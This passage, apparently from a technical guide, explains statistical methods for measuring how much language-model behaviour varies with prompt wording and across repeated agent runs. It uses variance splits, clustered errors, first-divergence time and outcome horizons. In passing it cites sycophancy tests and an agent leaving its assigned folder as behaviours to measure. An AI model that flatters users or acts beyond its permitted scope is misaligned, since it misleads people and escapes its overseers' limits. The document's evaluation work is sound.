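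This evidence is limited because, with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate link with size. The multiple-choice results also still relied on the first character of the reply. The model with the largest range on all five benchmarks, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason before answering, so some of its apparent fragility on those questions may come from the scoring method. Alkaeed cites an earlier study in which larger models were more robust. Neither result covers the far larger models now in wide use, so an evaluator has to measure a model's spread rather than infer it from size.

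## Measuring how much behaviour varies with wording

Measured rates differ between wordings even when the wording has no effect. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 16% of runs on each of ten wordings, and an evaluator runs each wording 20 times. By chance alone, the ten measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. To find the real spread, the evaluator has to estimate this sampling noise from the repeated runs and subtract it.

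### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if the behaviour occurs in a run and 0 if it does not. Wording i has the behaviour rate pᵢ, and μ is the average of these rates over all wordings. A single run differs from the overall average partly by chance and partly because of its wording:

Y − μ = (Y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − μ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the chance part Y − pᵢ averages to zero within each wording. What remains is

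μ(1 − μ) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The left-hand side is the total variance of a run on a randomly chosen wording. Var(pᵢ) is the variance between wordings, and its square root is the spread. The last term is the sampling noise within a wording. Both models in the earlier example refuse the request in 30% of runs, so the total is 0.21 for each. This is all sampling noise if the model refuses equally often on every wording, and all variance between wordings if the wording fully determines whether it refuses. An evaluator who runs each wording only once cannot tell these cases apart, because the total depends only on the average refusal rate.

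Statisticians call this split the law of total variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to benchmark scores, which vary partly because of the choice of questions and partly because of randomness in the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these parts data variance and prediction variance. The same arithmetic applies when wordings replace questions.

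To estimate both parts, the evaluator writes W wordings and runs each one K times. This is a nested design, because every run belongs to a single wording. Let p̂ᵢ be the measured rate for wording i, and s² the variance of the W measured rates. On average, s² equals the true variance between wordings plus the noise left over after K runs, so the estimate is

spread² = s² − mean of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(K − 1).

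The divisor is K − 1 rather than K because runs lie slightly closer to their own measured rate than to the true one. When wording matters little, the result can be negative, and researchers then usually report a spread of zero.

This correction comes from statistics rather than meteorology. ECMWF runs each ensemble member once per forecast, so the spread across members combines the effects of the starting state and the random physics.

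Repeating a single wording many times cannot replace the nested design. In *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications*, Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that repeated sampling from one phrasing measures uncertainty about that phrasing, not about the question behind it. They tested 179 questions, each in 15 versions, on a system that finds the right data source for business questions such as "Who are the suppliers that I need to pay?"

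### Ten wordings with 20 runs each

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator runs ten wordings 20 times each and counts how often the model agrees with a user's false claim. The counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12. That makes 32 cases in 200 runs, a mean rate of 0.16, with individual rates between 0 and 0.60. The calculation has three steps:

1. The squared distances of the ten rates from 0.16 add up to 0.314. Dividing by nine gives a variance of 0.0349, so the observed spread is 0.187.
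2. The product p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) is 0 for the two wordings with no cases and 0.24 for the wording with 12. Its average over all ten is 0.103, and dividing by 19 gives a noise variance of 0.0054.
3. Subtracting 0.0054 from 0.0349 leaves 0.0295, and the square root of that is a corrected spread of about 0.17.

Noise makes little difference here because the wordings differ so much. The chi-squared statistic is 46.7, whereas it would average about 9 if all ten wordings had the same rate.

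In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) made a similar split with real data. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on every model. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and sampling noise explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and noise 34%. Most of the rest came from differences between models, which do not matter to someone testing only one. If those differences are left out, and a model's particular reaction to a prompt is counted as part of the prompt's effect, prompts account for about 82% of the variance in originality and 31% of the variance in the number of ideas.

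The same replies gave very different splits for two measures, so an evaluator cannot use a noise estimate from one behaviour for another. The prompt shares are also probably too high for rewording alone, because five of the ten prompts used a different strategy, such as giving the model a creative persona, and only four were minor variations on the basic prompt.

### Why 200 runs are worth about 40

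If the evaluator in the ten-wording example treats all 200 runs as independent, the standard error of the mean is √(0.16 × 0.84/200), or 0.026, and the 95% interval is 0.16 ± 0.05. If the evaluator instead treats each wording as one observation, the standard error is 0.187/√10, or 0.059. The multiplier for ten observations is 2.26 rather than the usual 1.96, so the interval becomes 0.16 ± 0.13.

The wider interval is the right one for the average rate over all the wordings that users might choose. Twenty runs of one wording share whatever is peculiar to that wording, so the twentieth adds much less information than a run of a new wording would. The loss depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of a single run's variance that lies between wordings. Here it is about 0.21. The variance of the mean is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

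1 + (K − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.21 ≈ 5,

which makes the 200 runs worth about 40 independent ones.

The narrower interval is nearly right for the average rate on only these ten wordings, where sampling noise is the only source of error and the margin is 0.046. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, similarly separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. An evaluator who writes "0.16 ± 0.05" should add that the margin covers only the wordings tested.

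Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for related pairs:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores from the same group. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In the ten-wording example, each wording is a group, and the formula gives a margin of ±0.11. This is smaller than ±0.13 because the formula does not adjust for having only ten groups.

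Miller also calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. Of the three, MGSM is most like a wording ensemble, since a translation is a kind of rewording.

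Choosing the unit can be difficult. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on a test whose "sample size" is ambiguous because it has three topics, 150 questions, ten answers to each question and one trained model. An ensemble built from several original prompts has the same problem. Wordings of one prompt resemble each other, so an evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts should treat all the wordings of an original prompt as one group.

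Collecting more data with the same judge and prompt can make a confidence interval less reliable. Messing (2026) simulated this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies. Three language models judged the same pairs of replies, using five versions of the judging prompt. With 100 pairs, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 pairs, they covered it only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around the result for its own judge and prompt.

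The interval of ±0.13 is imprecise because it assumes that the average of ten rates is roughly normally distributed, but eight of the ten are 0.20 or lower and one is 0.60. Without the wording that produced the 0.60, the mean would fall to 0.11 and the corrected spread to 0.09. If one in ten of the wordings people use has a rate that high, an evaluator who picks ten at random has a 35% chance of missing them all, and will then report a mean that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against normal-theory intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the ten measured rates, would allow a lopsided interval, but it cannot account for high-rate wordings that the evaluator never tried. Publishing all ten rates lets readers see how much the mean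 and spread depend on one of them.

### More wordings or more runs

The variance of the mean rate is

σ_b²/W + σ_w²/(WK),

where σ_b² is the variance between wordings and σ_w² the sampling noise of a single run. With a fixed budget of 200 runs, WK is always 200 and the noise term stays the same, while the wording term shrinks as the number of wordings grows. The best way to estimate the mean is therefore to run 200 wordings once each. But that design gives no estimate of the noise, and so none of the spread. The table shows the trade-off, using the variances from the ten-wording example (0.0295 and 0.108).

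| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the mean rate | Standard error of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 2 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.6 points | No estimate possible |

The last column assumes normally distributed rates, so the errors would be larger for rates as skewed as these. About five runs per wording seems sensible, and 20 is too many. Even with unlimited runs of the original ten wordings, the standard error of the mean would fall only from 5.9 to 5.4 points.

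New wordings also cost more than extra runs, because someone has to check that each one keeps the meaning. If writing and checking a wording costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per wording that gives the most precise mean is

K = √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²).

With c = 10, this gives about six runs per wording. Twenty runs would be best only if each new wording cost as much as about 110 runs. This could happen if an expert has to check long prompts and the runs are short, but it is unlikely for long agent tasks, where a single run can be expensive.

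Repeated runs can reduce error only to a similarly limited extent when the evaluator samples tasks rather than wordings. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 across models on a code benchmark. Unlimited repeats of the same tasks would reduce the standard error by only about 3% at a correlation of 0.95, and by 23% at 0.59.

These calculations need variances that the evaluator does not know in advance, so Messing recommends a small pilot. For a test with N questions, V wordings applied to every question and R runs of each combination, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

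σ²(questions)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(question–wording)/(NV) + σ²(noise)/(NVR).

The question–wording term covers cases where a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Messing tried this approach on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, starting with a pilot of 30 questions. Guided by the projections, the design added questions until all 200 in the pool were in use, and then added wordings. At larger budgets, this guided design had about half the error of one with a single wording. Using one wording and asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design. Wording had little effect on average accuracy, which ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. It accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average, but would have accounted for 70% if Messing had included a faulty fifth prompt and marked its cut-off answers wrong.

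The pilot may also show that money is better spent on something other than testing more wordings. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between the language models used as judges accounted for 73% of the variance, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and raised the cost to 120 times that of one judge and one prompt.

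Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, unless that is the temperature of interest. If one token decides the outcome and the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature zero every rate above one half becomes 1 and every other rate becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If a single token decided the behaviour in the ten-wording example, nine wordings would drop to 0 and one would rise to 1. The mean would fall from 16% to 10%, and the spread would rise from 17 to 32 points. Evaluators should therefore measure the spread at the temperature users will get.

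### How many wordings a benchmark needs

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, offer a recipe for choosing the number of prompt variants when the aim is to measure a model's average score on a benchmark:

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The researchers suggest 0.01 and 10%.
2. Define the permitted changes, such as different instructions, answer markers or spacing.
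3. Run a fairly cheap reference model on many variants, for example 100. For each smaller number n, draw sets of n variants from the 100, and record how far the mean and variance of their scores are from those of the full set. The number needed is the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these gaps is no more than the margin.
4. Run every model on that many randomly chosen variants, and report the distribution of scores instead of a single figure.

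They applied the recipe to five leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, using MMLU, the science test GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. On each benchmark, one model's score had a standard deviation of about 6 or 7 percentage points across variants, while the other four had about 3 points or less. Some models' MMLU scores barely changed. The number of variants needed differed between benchmarks and between models. The small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, so it could serve as a cheaper, cautious guide to the number needed.

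A standard approximation for the number of variants needed is (1.96 × spread/margin)². For a margin of 1 point, a model with a spread of 1 point needs about four variants, one with a spread of 3 points needs about 35, and one with a spread of 7 points needs about 190. With a pool of 100, the recipe would give about 65 for a spread of 7 points instead of 190, because as n approaches 100 the drawn set becomes the whole pool and the gap shrinks to zero, whatever the true uncertainty. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the number the recipe gives.

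The suggested margin is also too loose for measuring the spread. Lior and colleagues apply the same 0.01 to the variance, but the largest variance they found was 0.0051. An estimate of 0.0001 for that model would fall within this margin but put the spread at 1 point instead of 7. An evaluator who wants to measure the spread should set a separate margin for it, perhaps as a percentage of its value.

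Estimating a behaviour rate on a single prompt takes many more wordings than estimating a benchmark average. In the ten-wording example, where the observed spread was 18.7 points, a margin of error of 5 points would require about 54 wordings with 20 runs each, and a margin of 1 point would require more than 1,300.

### Variation in the average and on single items

Averages vary less than single answers because, as in the results of Hua and colleagues, changes on different questions cancel out. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how often this happens. The global span is the gap between the best and worst wording after averaging over all questions. The local span is the gap between the best and worst wording for each question, averaged afterwards. The interaction fraction,

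1 − global span/local span,

is the part of the variation that no fixed ranking of the wordings can explain. Suppose one wording makes a model answer question A correctly and question B wrongly, and another wording does the reverse. The global span is then 0, the local span is 1 and the interaction fraction is 100%. If one wording were best for every question and another were worst, the fraction would be zero.

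Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets not used in training. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing only the wordings that did best and worst overall would miss more than half of the variation. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few wordings did badly on nearly every question. The fraction fell from 66% in the smaller Qwen model to 41% in the larger one, and by much less between the two Llama models. The models always output their most probable token, so sampling noise did not inflate the figures. It is unknown whether the figures hold for much larger models.

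The difference between averages and single answers also helps explain two results that seem to conflict. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attributed more than half of the variance in single answers on MMLU to small changes in the prompt. Messing's figure was 2.7%, but for the variance of an average over 200 questions. If differences between questions and the question–wording effect contribute equally to the variance of single answers, wording's share is a half. In an average over 200 questions and four wordings, the variance between questions is divided by 200 and the question–wording variance by 800, so wording's share falls to a fifth. The studies also used different models and different changes, which may account for the rest of the gap.

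Romanou and colleagues estimated the prompt's share across their benchmarks at roughly half for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each version of a question only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits that may include sampling noise. Running a subset of the questions twice would have shown how much of the share was noise.

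When variance is measured on each question separately, a weak model can look stable because it fails consistently, since a question it gets wrong under every wording has zero variance. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions wrong under every wording and gets the other 20 right under half of the wordings. Model B gets 60 right under every wording and the other 40 right under half of them. The variance across wordings is 0.25 for each question whose answer changes, so the average over all 100 questions is 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, and A appears steadier.

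Sadrieh corrects for this by averaging only over solvable questions, those the model answers correctly under at least one wording. Model A's figure then rises to 0.25, while B's stays at 0.10. But the correction depends on how many wordings are tested. A question that a model answers correctly under 5% of all possible wordings has a 23% chance of counting as solvable in a test with five wordings, and a 54% chance with 15. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of wordings.

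For behaviours other than correct answers, a rate of zero under every wording can be what the developer wants, as when a model always refuses a dangerous request. But if the model never completes an attack because it lacks the skill, the zero rate is not evidence of how wording would affect a more capable model. An evaluator can separate these cases by checking whether the model can do the task when it is clearly allowed to. Evaluators should also report the share of items with a constant rate alongside the average variance.

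### A trial on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Most of this evidence concerns whether models answer correctly. In mid-2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent five days testing whether rewording also changes how models behave in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They tested 14 models on 26 variations of each original prompt, from typing errors and formatting to changes of sentiment and framing. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. Language models scored the replies yes or no for honesty and persuasion, and from 0 to 1 for sycophancy.

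The results were mostly inconsistent, and an effect that appeared in one model or test usually did not appear in another. The participants had expected more capable models to be less sensitive, and changes of tone or framing to matter more than typing errors, but found no clear sign of either. Many scores also started close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed the score more than repeating the original did for almost every model. Most models also showed this pattern in the other two tests, but less clearly. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. A few weak Llama models seem to account for much of that difference. A hypothetical framing may also change what a good answer would be, in which case it is not a perturbation.

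Sampling noise probably explains some of the inconsistency. With four runs per wording, a yes-or-no behaviour whose true rate was 16% for every wording would have an observed spread of about 18 points, almost as large as in the ten-wording example. A graded score usually varies less from run to run, which may be one reason the sycophancy results were clearer. Four runs are too few to measure the effect of any one variation, but using 26 variations with four runs each is reasonable for estimating the overall spread on one prompt, provided the evaluator subtracts the noise.

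The project's main limitation was that it used only seven original prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. Running or rewording these prompts more times could not show whether the results apply to other situations in which a model might lie, persuade or flatter.

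## Finding how far ahead behaviour can be predicted

The spread describes how much a behaviour varies at one point, usually the final answer. This variation can grow over a long run. Two agents that start from slightly different prompts may do the same things for many turns and then act differently. An evaluator who wants to predict one run from another needs to know how long the two are likely to stay similar.

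### Why growth rates suit text badly

Researchers estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of small errors, by comparing two runs. If the runs start a small distance δ(0) apart and are δ(t) apart after t steps, their average growth rate is

λ = (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)).

Strictly, the exponent is the limit of this rate as the starting distance approaches zero and the time grows without bound. Real experiments are finite, so researchers usually plot the logarithm of the distance against time and take the slope before the distance levels off. If a gap grows from one millionth to one thousandth in 50 steps, the slope is ln(1000)/50, or about 0.14 per step, and the gap doubles about every five steps. A forecaster can then use this rate to work out the horizon for any other small starting error.

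This works only if the gap can start tiny and grow smoothly. Text changes only in whole tokens, so the distance between two texts stays at zero and then jumps. The numbers inside the model change continuously, and Jaca and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the gap between those.

One experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate long texts such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Each run added a different random change of about 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings and generated the text at temperature zero. The experiment then compared the hidden states (the model's internal numbers for each token) between runs. The change had to be large enough to register in the model's 16-bit arithmetic but too small to alter the first token of the reply.

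About 90% of pairs followed the same pattern. The two runs began with identical tokens, while the disturbance persisted in the hidden states but sometimes shrank, which made the measured exponent negative. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped to its upper limit. Exponential curves mostly fitted the data poorly, and a fitted exponent would depend heavily on whether the fit included the jump. After the jump, the two runs also have different input texts, so how fast they separate no longer measures how a tiny error grows.

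Jaca and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler measure, the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens generated before two runs first choose different tokens. A short time indicates high sensitivity. Some pairs reach the end of the text without diverging. An evaluator should record these as "longer than the run", because leaving them out would make the model look more sensitive than it is.

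A rough model explains why two runs stay identical for a long time and then suddenly split. Suppose that at each token there is a fixed chance h that the two leading candidates are close enough for the disturbance to swap them. The chance that two runs are still identical after n tokens is then (1 − h)ⁿ, and the median first-divergence time is about 0.69/h. If h is 1 in 1,000, half of all pairs split within about 690 tokens, and only about 1 in 22,000 stays identical for 10,000 tokens. The real chance probably varies from token to token, since some words are much easier to predict than others.

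The abruptness seems to come from the choice of token rather than from the network. Jaca and colleagues followed a disturbance through the layers for a single token and found that it grew in the early layers, held steady in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled its effect.

### How a disturbance travels through a run

A change in the prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed identical to the end, because the model generated enough identical tokens to fill the window before the change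 affected any of them, and the window then no longer included the altered prompt. With long windows, the altered prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged, but later than with very short windows.

The result for medium windows may matter for agents whose harness deletes or summarises old context. If two runs are still identical when the harness removes the original prompt, differences in the prompt's wording can no longer make them diverge. If they have already diverged, removing the prompt will not undo this, because the difference is now in the text the model has written. This is an inference from a small model with an artificial limit on attention, and nobody appears to have tested it on agents.

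The evidence about diverging runs comes from that one model. The researchers also tested Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, but repeated only the measurements inside the layers. The disturbance was embedding noise, which no user could produce by typing. Rewording a prompt changes whole tokens and usually disturbs the input far more, so the responses will often differ from the first word. First-divergence times measured with embedding noise are therefore best treated as an upper limit for rewordings.

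Language models train on text written by people but generate by reading their own output, so early mistakes can lead to more mistakes, an old problem in the field. A positive exponent for ordinary generation would give the rate at which this happens, but Farid lists the exponent as unmeasured. Until someone measures it reliably, an evaluator can report how long runs stay alike but should not extrapolate a growth rate.

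### Same words, same plan, same outcome

Two runs can stop matching word for word long before they differ in any way a user would care about. For example, "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Canberra" differ from the first token but mean the same thing. It therefore makes sense to measure three separate horizons.

| What stays the same | How to compare two runs | Comparison for unrelated runs |
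|---|---|---|
| Tokens | First-divergence time | They usually differ within a few tokens |
| Meaning or plan | A judge decides whether both are pursuing the same idea, or a program compares sentence embeddings | The same comparison on runs of different tasks |
| Outcome | Check whether both show the behaviour | They disagree with probability 2b(1−b), where b is the base rate |

When Jaca and colleagues compared whole sentences instead of single tokens, the distance between runs grew more gradually. They used a separate program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a change in wording affected the distance less than it did in the hidden states.

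The outcome can stay predictable for longer still, because many different texts lead to the same result. For example, a model can word a refusal in thousands of ways. Some influences on the outcome, such as the difficulty of the task and the habits the model learned in training, also last for the whole run. Agents also get feedback, so one that edits the wrong file may see a failed test and correct the mistake, which brings it back towards the result of a run that edited the right file at once.

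The outcome horizon is not always long, though. If an agent deletes its only copy of a file, a choice made in one turn determines the outcome.

### A procedure for the outcome horizon

Suppose the behaviour is agreeing with a user's false claim, scored at every turn of a 40-turn conversation. Its base rate is 0.3, so the scores of two unrelated conversations differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The evaluator can set the prediction horizon at the turn where the scores of reworded versions of the same conversation differ 21% of the time, half the rate for unrelated conversations.

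1. Draw about 50 original prompts from the population of interest, write ten checked rewordings of each, and run every rewording once. Run each original ten times as well, to measure sampling noise.
2. At chosen turns, record whether each run shows the behaviour. If k of n runs from one original show it, the share of pairs that disagree is 2k(n−k)/(n(n−1)). With three out of ten, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%.
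3. Average this share over the originals, separately for reworded and identical prompts.
4. Calculate the saturation level from pairs of runs that come from different originals, at the same turn.
5. Find the first turn at which disagreement reaches half the saturation level and stays there at the next check.

One half is a natural threshold for a yes-or-no behaviour. A forecaster who assumes that a new run will do whatever one earlier run did is wrong as often as the two runs disagree. If they disagree 21% of the time, the forecast's average squared error is 0.21. A forecaster who always quotes the base rate of 0.3 has the same average squared error, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Beyond this point, a single earlier run predicts the behaviour less accurately than the base rate does. At the threshold, the original prompt accounts for half of the variance in the behaviour, so the intraclass correlation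 has fallen to 0.5.

An ensemble remains useful for longer than a single run. If the forecast is the share of n earlier runs that showed the behaviour, its average squared error is

(D/2)(1 + 1/n),

where D is the disagreement between pairs. With ten runs and a disagreement of 21%, the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the base rate. The ensemble would lose its advantage only when disagreement reached about 38%.

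The results might look like this hypothetical table.

| Turn | Disagreement, identical prompts | Disagreement, reworded prompts | Disagreement, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% | 42% |
| 10 | 11% | 17% | 42% |
| 20 | 16% | 24% | 42% |
| 40 | 26% | 33% | 42% |

Disagreement between runs reaches 21% at about turn 16 when the prompts are reworded, and at about turn 30 when they are identical. Sampling noise alone would therefore eventually make one run a poor predictor of another, and rewording the prompt makes this happen about 14 turns earlier.

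The horizon is imprecise because the disagreement curve rises slowly, so a small error in measured disagreement can move the horizon by many turns. If disagreement varies between originals with a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 originals give a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The horizon for reworded prompts in the table could then be anywhere between turn 9 and turn 26. More originals would narrow this range.

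The saturation level needs recalculating at each turn when the behaviour is cumulative, such as whether an agent has left its assigned folder yet. If 2% of runs have done so by turn 1 and 30% by turn 40, the saturation level rises from about 4% to 42%. Comparing results at turn 1 with the final saturation level would make the runs look highly predictable because little has happened yet. Runs that finish early should keep their last recorded state, so that results for later turns include more than just the slowest runs.

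Some outcomes, such as whether a repair works, can be measured only at the end of a run. For these, an evaluator can save the run at several points, continue it ten times from each, and measure how often the final results disagree. Disagreement usually shrinks as the saved point moves later, and the outcome becomes settled roughly where disagreement falls below half its saturation level. The UK AI Security Institute used a similar approach but replayed from only one late point, just before an attack, when the outcome was already certain.

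The procedure uses standard arithmetic and its logic comes from weather forecasting, but nobody appears to have published an outcome horizon for reworded prompts. The nearest evidence comes from repeated runs on identical prompts.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three openly available models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, each in two harnesses. Every combination attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each task requires a fix to a real software project, and automatic tests determine whether the fix works.

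The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median first-divergence time was 5 tokens at temperature 1 and 56 tokens at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. It then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. A single pair cannot establish that the 94th token caused the failure, since later choices may also have mattered. Continuing both texts many times from that token would test whether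 it did.

Scores for the whole benchmark varied much less than the individual runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Someone who runs two agents once each could still mistake a lucky run for an improvement of 2 or 3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and about 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

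To see how much the results of single tasks change, the researchers calculated the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts, known as pass@k, and in all k, written pass^k. If an agent solved a task in c of m recorded attempts, the estimates for that task are

at least one: 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k)
all k: C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task solved in 8 of 10 attempts, any five attempts include at least one success, but the chance that all five succeed is only 56/252, or 22%. The benchmark figures are averages over all tasks.

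DeepSWE-preview, in the harness it was trained with, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the figures for five attempts would be 88% and 0.5%. If the task alone decided the result, both would be 34.4%. The actual figures lie between these extremes. The agent nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves others, and gets varying results on many.

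These figures also allow a rough check on the outcome horizon. The five attempts had mixed results on 37.4% of tasks (52.9 minus 15.5). In each of these groups, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree if the split is one against four, and 6 disagree if it is two against three. Across all tasks, two attempts at the same task therefore disagree between 15% and 22% of the time. Attempts at unrelated tasks would disagree 2 × 0.344 × 0.656 = 45% of the time, which is the saturation level. So although the texts diverge almost immediately, the final results disagree at just under half the saturation level at most. For Devstral-2 in the simpler harness, which solved 63.5% of tasks on average, 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% every time, the same calculation gives 11% to 16%, against a saturation level of 46%.

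Under the half-saturation rule, the outcome horizon for both agents is longer than the task when every attempt uses the same prompt. Rewording the task would make attempts disagree more, and for DeepSWE-preview a small increase would be enough to cross the half-saturation threshold. Much of the agreement between attempts probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks, which affects every attempt equally.

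### Where variation at temperature zero comes from

The coding agents' results still varied between runs at temperature zero. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores at this setting ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% in the simpler harness. Across the six combinations of model and harness, the standard deviation at temperature zero was at least as high as at the recommended temperature, and in several cases higher.

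One cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 2048 and 4096 come only in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2048 therefore gives 2048, and adding another 1 still gives 2048. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 2050. A language model adds up thousands of numbers to score each token, and its processors split these sums into parts and compute them in parallel.

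Inference software can split sums differently, and so round them differently, depending on the hardware and how many requests are batched together. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. If the chance of such a swap were constant, DeepSWE-preview's median of 56 tokens before two runs diverge would correspond to about 1.2% per token. Agents' tools add further variation, since a program may finish in time in one run and time out in another.

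*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* tested the effect of batching by changing only how requests were grouped in artificial loops that feed a blend of tokens back to the model. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The calculations used 64-bit arithmetic, with rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, which reach size one after about 400 steps at a growth rate of 0.091 per step. These proportions do not carry over to ordinary generation, which works differently, but they show that whether a rounding error changes the text can depend on the model's state.

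Evaluators who run a model on their own computers can make runs repeatable by fixing the hardware and the batch size. This helps them find faults in the harness, but it does not make behaviour predictable. Jaca and colleagues had repeatable runs, and a change of 0.0004 in the embeddings still made them diverge. Repeating a run exactly also does not show what the model does when the server is busier or the prompt has an extra comma.

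Setting the temperature to zero can also change the behaviour being measured. DeepSWE-preview's average score in the simpler harness fell from 31.4% at a temperature of 1 to 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Farid saw a similar effect in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 school mathematics problems. The model reached an answer in 61% of runs at its recommended temperature of 0.6 but in only 28% at 0.2, where it often kept returning to the same step until it ran out of tokens. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

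### Predicting long agent runs

If every step had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, an agent would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation can be badly wrong. The task's difficulty can also matter more than the number of steps.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the difficulty of simulated tasks where the true state was known at every step. In one puzzle, an agent moved objects between rooms and containers, and the researchers changed how many rooms, containers and objects it had to track. With a limit of 40 steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 to track and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, its success rate dropped at about 14. For three other models, the drop came at about 10, 16 and 19.

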